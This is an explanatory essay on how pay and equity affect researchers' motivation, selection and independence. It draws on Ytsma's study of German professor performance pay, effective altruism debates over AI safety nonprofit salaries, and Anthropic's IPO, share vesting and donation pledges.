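Germany changed how it paid professors in the early 2000s. *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation* (Ytsma, 2022) uses this change to study pay and research output across all of German academia. Under the old scheme, a professor's salary rose automatically with age until 49. The new scheme set a flat basic salary and let universities add bonuses of up to €5,241 a month, or more in some cases.

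Ytsma cites a calculation that only 16.5% of professors received bonuses before the new scheme. In 2006, 77% of professors in the scheme received them. Most of the money went on bonuses to attract or retain professors, who often had to show another offer to negotiate one. The rest rewarded work in the current post, sometimes under agreements that set targets for publications and grants.

The reform changed which professors earned more, but the law required average professorial pay to stay the same. It therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a general raise, and more about what happens when researchers' pay depends on what other employers would offer them.

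#### Separating effort from selection

Professors appointed after the reform took effect (January 2005 in most states) automatically received performance pay. Existing professors kept the old scheme unless they changed jobs or renegotiated their contracts. Ytsma measured the effect on effort by comparing academics who got their first tenured post just after the reform with those who got theirs just before.

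Ytsma used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much each group's output changed. For example, if the later group went from 2.0 to 2.6 papers a year and the earlier group from 2.0 to 2.3, the estimated effect would be 0.3 papers a year. Because the method follows the same people over time, a difference in talent between the groups cannot by itself produce the result. The estimate would be misleading if academics had timed their appointments to suit the reform, but she found no sign that more productive academics had waited for it. She also found no effect when she compared two groups who had both gained tenure before the reform.

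New professors had no choice of scheme, so selection had to be measured among professors already in post, who could switch to the new scheme but never switch back. The old scheme's salary overtook the new basic salary at age 33 or 43, depending on rank, so older professors generally gave up more guaranteed pay by switching.

Suppose switching to performance pay would cut one professor's basic pay by €200 a month and an older colleague's by €900. An expected bonus of €300 a month would make switching worthwhile for the first but not the second. If performance pay appeals to productive people, a given rise in productivity should therefore do less to make an older professor switch. Ytsma found this pattern and concluded that performance pay attracted more productive academics.

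#### More papers, but not better ones

Ytsma found that performance pay increased the number of publications by 14% to 18%, or almost one extra paper per professor every three years. The average quality of publications fell by 9% to 10%, equivalent to 3.6 fewer citations per paper. The true effect on quantity may be larger, because some academics in the comparison group later switched to performance pay. When Ytsma excluded them, the estimated increase was 17% to 23%.

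The fall in average quality did not come only from adding weaker papers to the same number of good ones. The response varied with how productive the academics were:

- The least productive academics increased their output most, but they did not produce high-quality work.
- The most productive academics also published more, but no more work of the highest quality.
- Academics in the middle published no more papers than before, and fewer of their papers were of high quality.

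Ytsma also compared the text of papers with earlier publications to measure their novelty, and with later ones to measure their influence, judged by how closely later work resembled them. On average, the additional papers were not among the most novel or influential.

#### Why rewards for quality may not protect it

Universities considered citations and journal rankings as well as the number of papers, so they did reward quality. Ytsma's model shows how quality can fall anyway. A researcher divides her effort between quantity and quality, and more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. In simplified form, the reward scheme changes her effort on quality by

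(Q − dN) / (1 − d²)

Here N is her total reward for effort on quantity, and Q is her total reward for effort on quality. Each includes bonuses and the better job offers she can expect later. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two kinds of effort compete.

If N is 0.5, Q is 0.2 and d is 0.6, her effort on quality falls by about 0.16, even though she is paid to increase it. If the two compete less, so that d is 0.2, her effort on quality rises by about 0.10. Ytsma assumes that d is lower for more able researchers, which helps explain why they might maintain their quality when others let it fall.

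In this model, a researcher's interest in the work is part of a basic level of effort that pay does not change, so nobody loses motivation. The German results therefore do not show crowding out, but they don't rule it out either.

The professors responded to the prospect of better offers, but explicit bonuses for work in their current posts had no additional effect. Ytsma could separate the two effects because academics who expected to join the new scheme could start improving their records as soon as they knew about the reform, while the bonuses mattered only once they had joined.

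This finding complicates the case for fixed salaries at safety organizations. Even if a nonprofit pays no bonuses, its researchers may choose projects that would impress a frontier lab that might hire them. In Ytsma's model, researchers have a stronger incentive to produce a lot when quality is harder to judge, because employers then rely more on quantity. Raising the nonprofit's salaries would reduce the gain from leaving and could weaken this incentive. A high fixed salary might therefore protect a researcher's choice of questions, though nobody tested this in Germany.

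#### Where the best researchers went

According to Inside Higher Ed, an earlier study by Ytsma, *Lone stars or constellations?*, found that the top researchers clustered together more after the reform. High-quality departments hired far more productive people than other departments did and shed weaker ones, while lower-quality departments lost more of their productive scholars.

Performance pay can thus bring able researchers to some employers by taking them from others. If one safety organization raises its pay and recruits a researcher from another, the field may gain little unless the researcher does better work among stronger colleagues. The gain is clearer when the organization recruits someone who would otherwise not have worked on safety.

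### From a taste for science to a mission

No study appears to vary researchers' pay and also measure how much they care about their employer's mission. Stern measured neither motivation nor performance. Sauermann and Roach asked about motives in their surveys but used hypothetical salaries. The fellowship and German studies involved real money but measured only academic records and publications. None of these studies focused on AI researchers, and most of the data predate today's AI salaries.

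The pay discounts that researchers have studied are also small compared with the pay gaps in AI. A quarter off a frontier lab salary of $350,000 leaves about $260,000, still far more than the AI Security Institute offers. A taste for publishing as strong as Stern found would therefore not be enough to make most researchers take the lower salary. Those who do must value something else about the job, lack a lab offer, or belong to the minority who would not give up their preferred work for almost any salary.

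For an organization with ten posts, that minority matters more than the average. It needs only ten able people who would work for far less than they could earn elsewhere, and the variation in the surveys makes it plausible that such people exist. But surveys of students cannot show how many there are among experienced AI researchers, whether they are as able as the people who choose the labs, or whether they will still accept lower pay after they have children.

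Some candidates might choose a frontier AI lab over a nonprofit even if the nonprofit doubled its salary. The PhD students who preferred industry wanted resources as well as money, and frontier labs can offer computing power and access to unreleased models that few nonprofits can match. A researcher who joins a lab for those reasons may be as committed to safety as one who stays away.

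## The argument over pay within AI safety

None of the studies of scientists focused on people who work on AI safety, so those who run, fund and staff safety organizations have argued about pay mainly from theory and their own experience. Much of the argument took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The movement helped make AI safety better known, and donors connected with it fund many safety organizations. As its funding grew, some of its organizations began to pay more than other charities, and members disagreed about whether they should.

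### The case for moderate pay

Critics of high pay expect it to attract people who care less about altruism than existing staff do, and expect these recruits to influence which questions an organization studies and whom it hires. If this happened at many organizations, the movement could gradually lose its focus on doing as much good as possible, a change they call value drift. They compare the movement to a ship that abler recruits would row faster but less committed ones might steer off course.

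Critics doubt that better interviews would solve the problem. An interviewer may notice that a candidate has no interest in altruism, but would struggle to tell a candidate who rates 8 out of 10 for altruism from one who rates 7. Critics think many such small differences could add up across a community.

Critics also worry about workplace culture. One remembers two people who did not share their group's values and caused so much conflict that some of its best staff nearly left. The story shows how much harm a bad match can do in a small group, but nothing in it suggests that the two joined for the money.

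A high salary might even put off the most altruistic candidates. Suppose a job at $90,000 attracts one excellent candidate, and the runner-up would do only half as much good. If the employer doubles the salary, it may attract a runner-up who is nearly as good. The first candidate would then make little difference by taking the job, so she may look for one that is harder to fill. One person in the debate admitted that they sometimes think this way about well-paid jobs. Another replied that the salary may be high because the employer has struggled to find anyone suitable.

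The critics are concerned about organizations that regularly pay more than about $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate. They don't object to salaries of around $80,000, and they think everyone should earn enough to meet their own and their dependants' needs.

However, "market rate" can mean either what similar jobs pay or what the person could earn elsewhere. Suppose an engineer who earns $300,000 at a company takes a research job at a nonprofit for $150,000, when similar research jobs pay $100,000. The nonprofit pays her 50% more than similar jobs would, but half of what she could earn. Much of the disagreement about whether effective altruist organizations overpay comes from people comparing the same salaries with different alternatives.

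Critics also accept that the risk of value drift may be worth taking if dangerous AI could arrive soon. Drift takes years to harm an organization, and one with only a few years to make a difference may need able people more than it needs to prevent drift. This concession matters a lot in AI safety because many people in the field expect very capable systems within a decade.

Work that makes AI more capable pays far better than work that makes it safer, a problem most charities don't face. Staff who care mostly about money might therefore push an AI safety organization towards commercial work. Leaders with a large payroll to meet might do the same, because customers and investors may be a steadier source of money than a few donors.

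Some supporters of lab-level pay think motives don't matter as long as the organization can measure success. An advance in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, is just as useful if the researcher made it for status. This is a good argument for problems with clear solutions, but much safety research is hard to judge.

### What a lower salary costs committed people

Supporters of higher pay reply that some committed people cannot easily afford a pay cut. *Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to AI safety research, examines why engineers who believe in the mission might stay in industry. Buying a house near the office or raising children is difficult on a typical nonprofit salary in the San Francisco Bay Area, and someone who has a mortgage and a family cannot easily reduce her spending.

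An engineer who takes a pay cut to work at a nonprofit may also keep losing income after she leaves. Suppose she gives up $100,000 a year for three years, then returns to industry and for ten years earns $40,000 a year less than she otherwise would have. The pay cut costs her $300,000, and the damage to her career costs another $400,000. The engineer who wrote the post thinks the second loss could easily be larger. He makes an exception for organizations that do large-scale machine learning research, but his examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, not nonprofits.

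Other participants in the debate knew colleagues who supported ageing parents, a disabled spouse or a spouse whose visa barred them from working. One participant wanted to afford a house and a family while spending every waking hour on the cause, and thought the movement's attitude to pay largely explained why it had so few experienced managers and founders. These are individual cases, but they show that a committed person can have good reasons to turn down a low salary.

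The critics would make exceptions for people with dependants. That is hard in practice, because an employer usually sets a salary before it knows who will take the job, and paying people according to their family circumstances may be illegal in some places. If a nonprofit wants to pay enough for a parent with a mortgage to take a job, it will probably have to pay a single person the same.

One sceptic found it odd that a very altruistic person would walk away from important work unless she earned $150,000. A supporter of higher pay answered that her work might be worth 50 or 100 times her salary, so she was in effect donating 98% or 99% of its value. Another participant pointed out that nobody could have paid her that much. Her sacrifice is the share she gives up of the most she could earn:

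1 − actual pay / highest possible pay

A researcher who earns $150,000 but could earn $500,000 gives up 70% of that, while a colleague on the same salary who could earn $160,000 gives up about 6%. An employer that sees only the salary cannot tell which of them gave up more.

#### Where higher pay would help most

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* applies the standard idea in labour economics that capping wages leads to shortages, and concludes that organizations short of talent should consider raising pay. But AI safety is short of only some kinds of worker. In late 2025 MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and are therefore extremely selective about junior hires.

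A higher starting salary would therefore bring more applicants for jobs that already have plenty. The case for higher pay is stronger for senior posts, because experienced researchers are scarce and tend to have better offers elsewhere and more dependants. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls it "a big ask" for people to give up the certainty of a high-paying career for an unfamiliar field.

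Higher pay might improve an organization's culture too. In a reply to *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes a recent push to raise salaries at animal charities. As he understands it, the charities became more professional and had less workplace harassment because they could choose from more candidates and replace staff who behaved badly. He gives no figures, so his account is no stronger evidence than the critic's story about two disruptive people.

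### Does accepting less pay show commitment?

Both sides agree that safety organizations need people who will choose the most useful work. They disagree about whether willingness to accept less pay identifies those people. Someone from a traditional charity might accept a low salary without caring which problems matter most. She might not be giving anything up if her other options are also at charities.

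One supporter of higher pay argued that generosity is a poor guide to whether someone will look for the most effective work, citing survey research on the general public led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola. The research measured "expansive altruism", a willingness to help others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. The correlation between them was about 0.24 (1 would be perfect), which the supporter called relatively weak.

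A correlation of 0.24 means that altruism slightly helps predict a focus on effectiveness. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who are more altruistic than average are also more focused on effectiveness than average, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

A commenter thought the figure was fairly large for personality research and, more importantly, doubted that it could settle the question. The researchers had chosen survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism. Such questions may predict that interest well without cleanly measuring either trait, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. The commenter also reported a correlation of 0.39 (uncertainty range 0.24 to 0.54) between effectiveness-focus and a similar measure of altruism. At 0.39, the 58% would become about 63%.

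Even if the survey's measurements were perfect, they would not show whether low pay works as a filter, because the survey did not ask anyone to accept a lower salary and job applicants in AI safety differ from the general public. The critic who had made the case for moderate pay nevertheless accepted that he had conflated willingness to work for less with commitment to the movement's principles. He still thought salary mattered, because recruiters would find it hard to test commitment directly.

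The supporter thought that people who fool themselves into believing their projects are effective are a bigger problem than people who pretend to be committed. He saw little reason to think that low pay would keep self-deceived people out, since someone who sincerely overrates her project may accept a large pay cut to work on it.

### How well low pay works as a filter

Paying less than other employers can raise the share of recruits who are committed to an organization's mission while reducing their number. Suppose 100 people apply to a safety organization and 40 of them are committed to its mission. It offers less than they could earn elsewhere, and 70% of the committed applicants and 40% of the others would accept. That leaves 28 committed people and 24 others, so the committed share rises from 40% to 54%, but the organization loses 12 committed applicants.

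Losing those 12 does the organization little harm if it has one vacancy and they are no better than the rest. But suppose 10 of the 40 are outstanding researchers with much better offers, and only 4 of them accept, compared with 24 of the other 30. The committed share is still 54%, but the organization has lost 6 of the 10 people it wanted most.

#### How private means distort the filter

Now suppose half the applicants in each group have private means (savings or family support). Among committed applicants, 90% of those with private means accept the discount, but only 50% of those without do. Among uncommitted applicants, the figures are 60% and 20%. The totals are again 28 and 24, but 36 of the 52 people who accept have private means. An uncommitted applicant with private means is more likely to accept than a committed applicant without them (60% versus 50%).

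Below-market pay can select for both commitment and wealth. Entry routes into AI safety may also favor those with more money, because career changers often do unpaid or badly paid work first. Some leave secure jobs and spend hundreds of hours on courses and applications, which is much easier with savings or a partner's income.

#### Comparing it with other tests

The organization could keep its salaries high and screen for commitment with references, interviews and trial tasks instead. A filter works better the more likely committed applicants are to pass it compared with uncommitted ones. The pay discount passes 70% of committed applicants and 40% of uncommitted ones, a ratio of 1.75. If good screening passed 80% of committed applicants and 30% of the others, the ratio would be about 2.7. But if uncommitted applicants learned what interviewers want to hear, 60% of them might pass, and the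 ratio would fall to about 1.3.

| Filter | Committed applicants left (of 40) | Others left (of 60) | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Pay discount | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| Good screening | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Screening that applicants have learned to pass | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Pay discount and good screening | 22 | 7 | 76% |
| Pay discount and screening that applicants have learned to pass | 22 | 14 | 61% |

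The last two rows are based on the assumption that people who accept less pay are as likely as others to pass the screening. In that case, using both filters gives the highest share of committed people but loses 18 of the 40 committed applicants. If both filters favour people with private wealth, the second adds less than the table shows.

Candidates may be finding it easier to sound committed, because more people now write about effective altruism and AI safety and the right vocabulary is easier to learn. *Considerations on Compensation* supports near-market pay but warns about candidates who pretend to share the mission. Some hiring staff in AI safety ask candidates which events they have attended and which programmes they have taken part in. These questions favour people who know the community, so an ambitious insider may do better than a committed government official from outside it.

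Accepting a low salary is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake, because the applicant has to live on it. But it stops being a useful test if she sees the job as a short step towards a better-paid one. References from people who have seen her turn down easier or more prestigious work would be more informative, though they favour people with contacts in the field. A trial task mainly tests ability, but it can reveal something about commitment if candidates have to choose which problem to work on and defend the choice.

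### Rapid growth and careerists

Since 2025, people in AI safety have worried less about attracting applicants and more about applicants' motives. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that active technical safety organizations had 620 full-time staff that year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Some will go into policy or return to university, but there are still many more fellows than those organizations could quickly hire. Fellows therefore have strong reasons to build impressive records and to say what employers want to hear.

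Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, making the programme almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field should grow much faster. He says he does not really understand the fear that growth would dilute quality, because funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high. He expects a larger field to achieve more even if the average researcher is less able.

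Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, disagreed in the comments on Kidd's post. He argued that some people the field rejects keep trying to get in, either by making themselves look better than they are, which makes every test less reliable, or by pressing for lower standards. He also thought that the typical MATS participant had become less suitable over several cohorts, and that half of the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

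Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved. He said that, in his experience, Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong.

Habryka pointed out that a lower acceptance rate does not prove that participants are better. For example, suppose a programme has 100 places, and its interviews pass 80% of committed applicants and 30% of others. In the first year, 200 committed people and 100 others apply, so it accepts a third of them. If it chooses at random among those who pass the interviews, about 84% of participants will be committed. Three years later, 400 committed people and 1,900 others apply. The acceptance rate falls to 4.3%, and the committed share of participants falls to 36%. The programme could exceed its first-year share only if its interviews became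 much better at telling the two groups apart.

The other measures do not settle the argument either. Kidd did not publish the ratings and scores, and he agreed with Habryka that mentors increasingly look for people who can carry out machine learning research, not people who understand strategy. Kidd sees this as a strength. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants. He said most people in the eighth were seriously worried about AI, but a few seemed to have hardly thought about the danger.

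One MATS mentor blamed incentives more than the people who apply. Mentors may want participants to spend three months thinking carefully about hard problems, but a paper that others easily recognize as an achievement does more for a participant's career. Choosing work for that reason is a mild form of careerism, and someone who is sincerely committed but needs a job afterwards could do it too. The mentor had started choosing people who seemed comfortable finishing with little to show.

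Kidd estimates that about 80% of MATS alumni work on AI safety, including 22% who do so at companies, and that about 2% work on making AI more capable at frontier labs. MATS therefore does not seem to be mainly a route into capabilities work. But a careerist could also take a well-paid safety job at a lab, so job titles are not enough to tell why people chose their jobs.

Habryka notes that machine learning jobs in industry are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world. He expects programmes that lead to these jobs to attract the most applicants. Lower salaries at nonprofits would not remove that attraction.

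### When committed people change

The argument for moderate pay assumes that careerists bring different values, but people who join for the mission can also change. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later left, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers trying to make AI safe helped speed up the development of more powerful systems. He writes that it is easy to think of some way almost any project could reduce risk. Money, prestige and the wish to have an impact then make people favour the arguments for what they already want to do.

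Ngo, for example, found that he had once voted down an essay about the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He still believes that researchers in this field think about their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of similar size. If he is right, choosing sincere people is not enough to prevent value drift, and a nonprofit that filters applicants by offering low pay could still drift if its staff depend on the labs for access, funding or future jobs.

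His essay is one former insider's interpretation, and it cannot separate the effect of pay from those of power, status and friendship. It also does not show that raising a nonprofit's salaries would cause the same problem. A researcher with a secure income might find it easier to criticize a lab because she would be less likely to need a job there.

Better data could settle part of the dispute. In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, the economist Seema Jayachandran suggests that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish statistics on the jobs and salaries their staff had before joining and after leaving, and ask staff what they would have done otherwise. The answers would show whether higher pay mostly draws people from companies or from other nonprofits.

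## Pay and staff movement at AI organizations

The biggest difference in pay between frontier labs and safety organizations is now in equity. In August 2026, Anthropic offered senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The AI Security Institute cannot match those salaries. A nonprofit with generous donors can come closer, as METR says it does, but it has no shares to give its staff.

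Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a listing price of $83 that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the combined stake of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average may be misleading because the seven cofounders own about $19.9 billion each. If the $232 billion includes their shares, the other employees hold about $17.5 million each on average.

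Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives a breakdown based on data from Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies.

| Value of shares | Employees | Proportion of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 million | 5,100 | 96% |
| Over $10 million | 2,800 | 53% |
| Over $100 million | 600 | 11% |

These are estimates before tax. Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator does not give enough detail to check them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. CNBC put the top group at 400 or more. If the table is roughly right, the typical employee holds a little over $10 million, which is 25 years' pay at $400,000 a year. Researchers may hold more or less. Of more than 500 jobs Anthropic had open in August, just over 60 were in AI research and engineering, and about 90 were in sales.

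When employees joined affects their total pay more than their seniority does. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, told CNN that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do much better financially than a senior one who joined in early 2026 (reported in Romanian by Antena 3, *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*). A researcher's total pay at a lab is therefore an even worse guide to her ability than her salary is.

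Even if a nonprofit fully matches a lab's salaries, a researcher who could get a lab job gives up equity by choosing the nonprofit. That sacrifice helps deter careerists, so matching is less likely to attract them than the salaries alone suggest. The exception is someone who sees the nonprofit as a route into a lab, since the equity makes that route more attractive.

### How employees earn and sell their shares

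Companies usually hand over shares in stages, called vesting, and employees who leave lose any unvested shares. At Anthropic nothing vests in the first six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026. Some employees have options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.89 for Anthropic's outstanding options, so a typical option was worth about $80 at the listing price.

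Suppose a lab offered a researcher a salary of $400,000 and 40,000 shares spread evenly over four years. The shares were worth $25 each when she joined, so they looked like an extra $250,000 a year. One year later, they are worth $83 each.

| Part of her pay | Value now | If she leaves | If the share price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 a year | It stops | No change |
| 10,000 vested shares | $830,000 | She keeps them | They fall to $415,000 |
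| 30,000 unvested shares | $2.49 million over three years | She loses them | They fall to $1.245 million |

If she moved to a nonprofit that matched her salary, she would still give up $830,000 a year for three years. But she keeps her vested shares wherever she works, and once she can sell them, they make a lower salary easier to accept.

Unvested shares therefore give people the most reason to stay when the price has risen a lot since they joined. At the end of June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to buy them, according to IBTimes UK. About $48 billion of that came from options that employees could not yet use. Someone who joins after the listing receives shares at the current price, so unless the price rises sharply again, she has less to lose by leaving than an earlier recruit with the same job.

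Before the listing, employees had few chances to sell their shares. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer, an arranged sale in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, could sell at about $25.91 a share. An employee who sold 10,000 shares so that her finances wouldn't depend on the company received about $259,000. By November those shares would have been worth $830,000, so she would have given up about $571,000.

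The listing gradually made it easier for employees to sell their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) says the remaining restrictions last up to 180 days. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million after the results, while the other $5.5 million stayed in Anthropic stock until as late as May 2027. The value of that stock could change a lot in that time. The price fell by about 10% between the end of the first day and the end of the third.

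### Why equity can affect independence

A high salary can make a researcher reluctant to annoy her employer because she would lose more if she were fired. Equity gives her another reason, since she loses money if the company does badly. Suppose a lab's safety researcher owns 40,000 shares worth $83 each and finds a problem that would delay a new model. If the delay would reduce the share price by 5%, reporting the problem would cost her $166,000. Acting on her report would cost a manager with $100 million in shares $5 million. A researcher at a nonprofit could earn the same salary but would have no shares to lose value if she reported the same problem.

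Shares can also give researchers a reason to be cautious rather than hide problems, because a safety failure could reduce the share price much more than a delay would. But shares give employees a personal stake only in harm to the company, which can differ widely from harm to everyone else.

Anthropic tries to keep financial interest out of certain decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, describes a trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors. The company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", whereas its researchers have a financial interest because shares are a large part of their pay. Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters but has no financial value. A company can therefore give employees a say without tying it to the share price, although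 these votes cover too few matters to offset the influence of their other shares.

Equity can make an employee less independent at first and more independent later. While she waits for her shares to vest, she has a strong reason to stay and to avoid conflict. Once they vest, she can leave without losing them, though she still gains if the price rises. After selling them, she may be freer than someone who has only earned a salary, because she can afford to lose her job.

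#### Asking candidates about the money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about keeping employees who are committed to the mission when there is so much money to be made. According to Fore, Anthropic now asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that he had told Anthropic he would not be happy.

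That answer is hard to interpret. A careerist would probably have said what the company wanted to hear, so a candidate who honestly says "no" might be a better colleague than one who gives a fluent "yes". Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews, which makes a rehearsed answer more likely. Candidates also answer before they have any shares to lose. Someone can sincerely accept losing money she has never had and feel differently three years later, when it would pay for her house.

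### What the donation pledges reveal

If Anthropic's employees give away much of their new wealth, that would be some evidence that high pay has not mainly attracted people who want money. About half of the staff take part in the company's share-donation programme, according to Canelakes. *TechCrunch* estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, at a share price of $95.

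Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to charity, on terms that depend on when they joined. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds one share for each. A $5 million pledge therefore directs $20 million to charity under the earlier terms and $10 million under the later ones.

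Anthropic's contribution works out at about $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If every pledge gets the full match, about 65% of the pledged money must come from the early group. Yet Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so that group is at most 18% of its present staff. Early recruits have more valuable shares, may pledge a larger part of them, and get a better match, so their larger contribution doesn't show that they care more or that later recruits came for the money. Comparing people hired just before and just after the cut-off would show how much the terms matter, since those groups probably have similar values.

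A large gift shows that someone is prosocial, but it doesn't show that she has mission motivation. Donors may support causes "from global health to animal welfare", according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. An employee could give millions to fight malaria and still choose research questions to impress her manager.

A pledge can also give a committed employee more reason to care about the share price. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in vested shares and pledges half to charity. She keeps $5 million, and her charities will receive $20 million. If the price halves, she loses $2.5 million and her charities lose $10 million. Even if she doesn't mind being poorer, she might care a great deal about the charities' loss, especially if they work on AI safety. She could then resist a delay at the lab for unselfish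 reasons.

The founders' pledges are larger but less certain. All seven say they will give away 80% of their equity, a total of $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. If they give the full amount, each will still have about $4 billion.

### Why people stay at a lab

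Benson told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic, and that employees were discouraged from leaving by how much it could cost them. He gave no departure rate. His company tracks the value of private shares, so he is well placed to estimate what employees would lose by leaving, but not to know why they stayed.

In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic presents its mission as an advantage in attracting talented people, according to Newmoney's Greek summary, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. It also warns that competition, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could pull the company away from its mission and damage its culture. At least 82% of the staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so most had been there for less than two years. A low departure rate among such recent hires is less impressive than it would be if they had joined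 five years ago.

Working conditions are a third possible reason to stay. A researcher may value the computing power, access to unreleased models, or her colleagues. She might mistake this for commitment to the mission, and realize her mistake only if the work became tedious.

When a researcher refuses an outside offer, the refusal does not necessarily show whether she stayed for the mission or for her unvested shares. In 2025 the press reported that Meta was making very large offers to researchers at other labs. Suppose a company offers $3 million a year to two researchers at a rival lab who each earn $400,000 in salary. The first has unvested shares worth $3 million a year and doesn't care about the lab's mission. The second has unvested shares worth $1 million a year and values working for the lab at $2.3 million a year. Staying is worth $3.4 million a year to the first and $3.7 million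 to the second, so both refuse the offer, and both may tell their friends that they stayed for the mission.

If the lab's share price then halves, staying is worth $1.9 million to the first researcher and $3.2 million to the second, so only the second still refuses the offer. A fall in the share price is therefore a better test than a large offer made while the price is rising, provided the fall doesn't also change people's minds about the lab's work.

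Joining dates could provide another test of whether equity keeps people from leaving. Two engineers who joined the same team a few months apart may do the same job for the same salary, but one may have much less to lose by leaving because the share price jumped in between. If people with less to lose are much more likely to leave, equity is keeping people there. The test would have to compare people hired close together, because those who joined Anthropic in 2021, when it was new, may differ in many ways from those who joined when it was worth hundreds of billions.

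Comparing salaries at different labs would not separate the reasons either. People who care about safety may accept lower pay to work at a lab with a safety mission. But a lab that hires only such people has fewer candidates to choose from and may have to pay more. These effects could offset each other, so two labs could pay the same even though one gets a large discount because of its mission.

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many employees would leave. Departures wouldn't prove that they had stayed only for the money, since a committed researcher might have wanted to start a nonprofit for years but waited until she could afford to. What leavers do next would be more informative than how many there are. OpenAI may soon provide a second case, since Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts its listing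 in 2027.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest recent example of someone putting his beliefs ahead of equity. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

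His timing made his warning more credible. If he had waited two months, he would have received some shares, and critics could have said he took the money first. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, and presumes their shares had vested by then. Those researchers may have been just as sincere, and might have given up more, since someone who leaves after three years can still have a large amount unvested.

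Coxon still has shares in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic lost ground. That seems an unlikely motive, because he accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But the shares may have made it easier for him to leave without a new job, and an equally worried colleague with no savings might have stayed.

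Outsiders don't know what he wanted when he joined Anthropic, so his case doesn't establish whether its pay attracted a careerist who then changed his mind or failed to corrupt a committed man. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His case shows that a large expected gain does not always keep someone at a lab, but not how often such gains do keep people there.

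*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's public agreement suggests that employees with a stake in the company can still say alarming things about it. Someone who believes that labs are taking terrible risks may also stay because she thinks she can reduce them from inside. Whether people like Coxon and Hubinger leave or stay may therefore depend on what they think will help, and have little to do with how much they care.

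#### Signing a letter

Far more people have protested without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike employees who resigned, signatories could keep their salaries and continue vesting equity. But if slower development would make AI companies less valuable, employees who supported it were arguing against their own financial interest.

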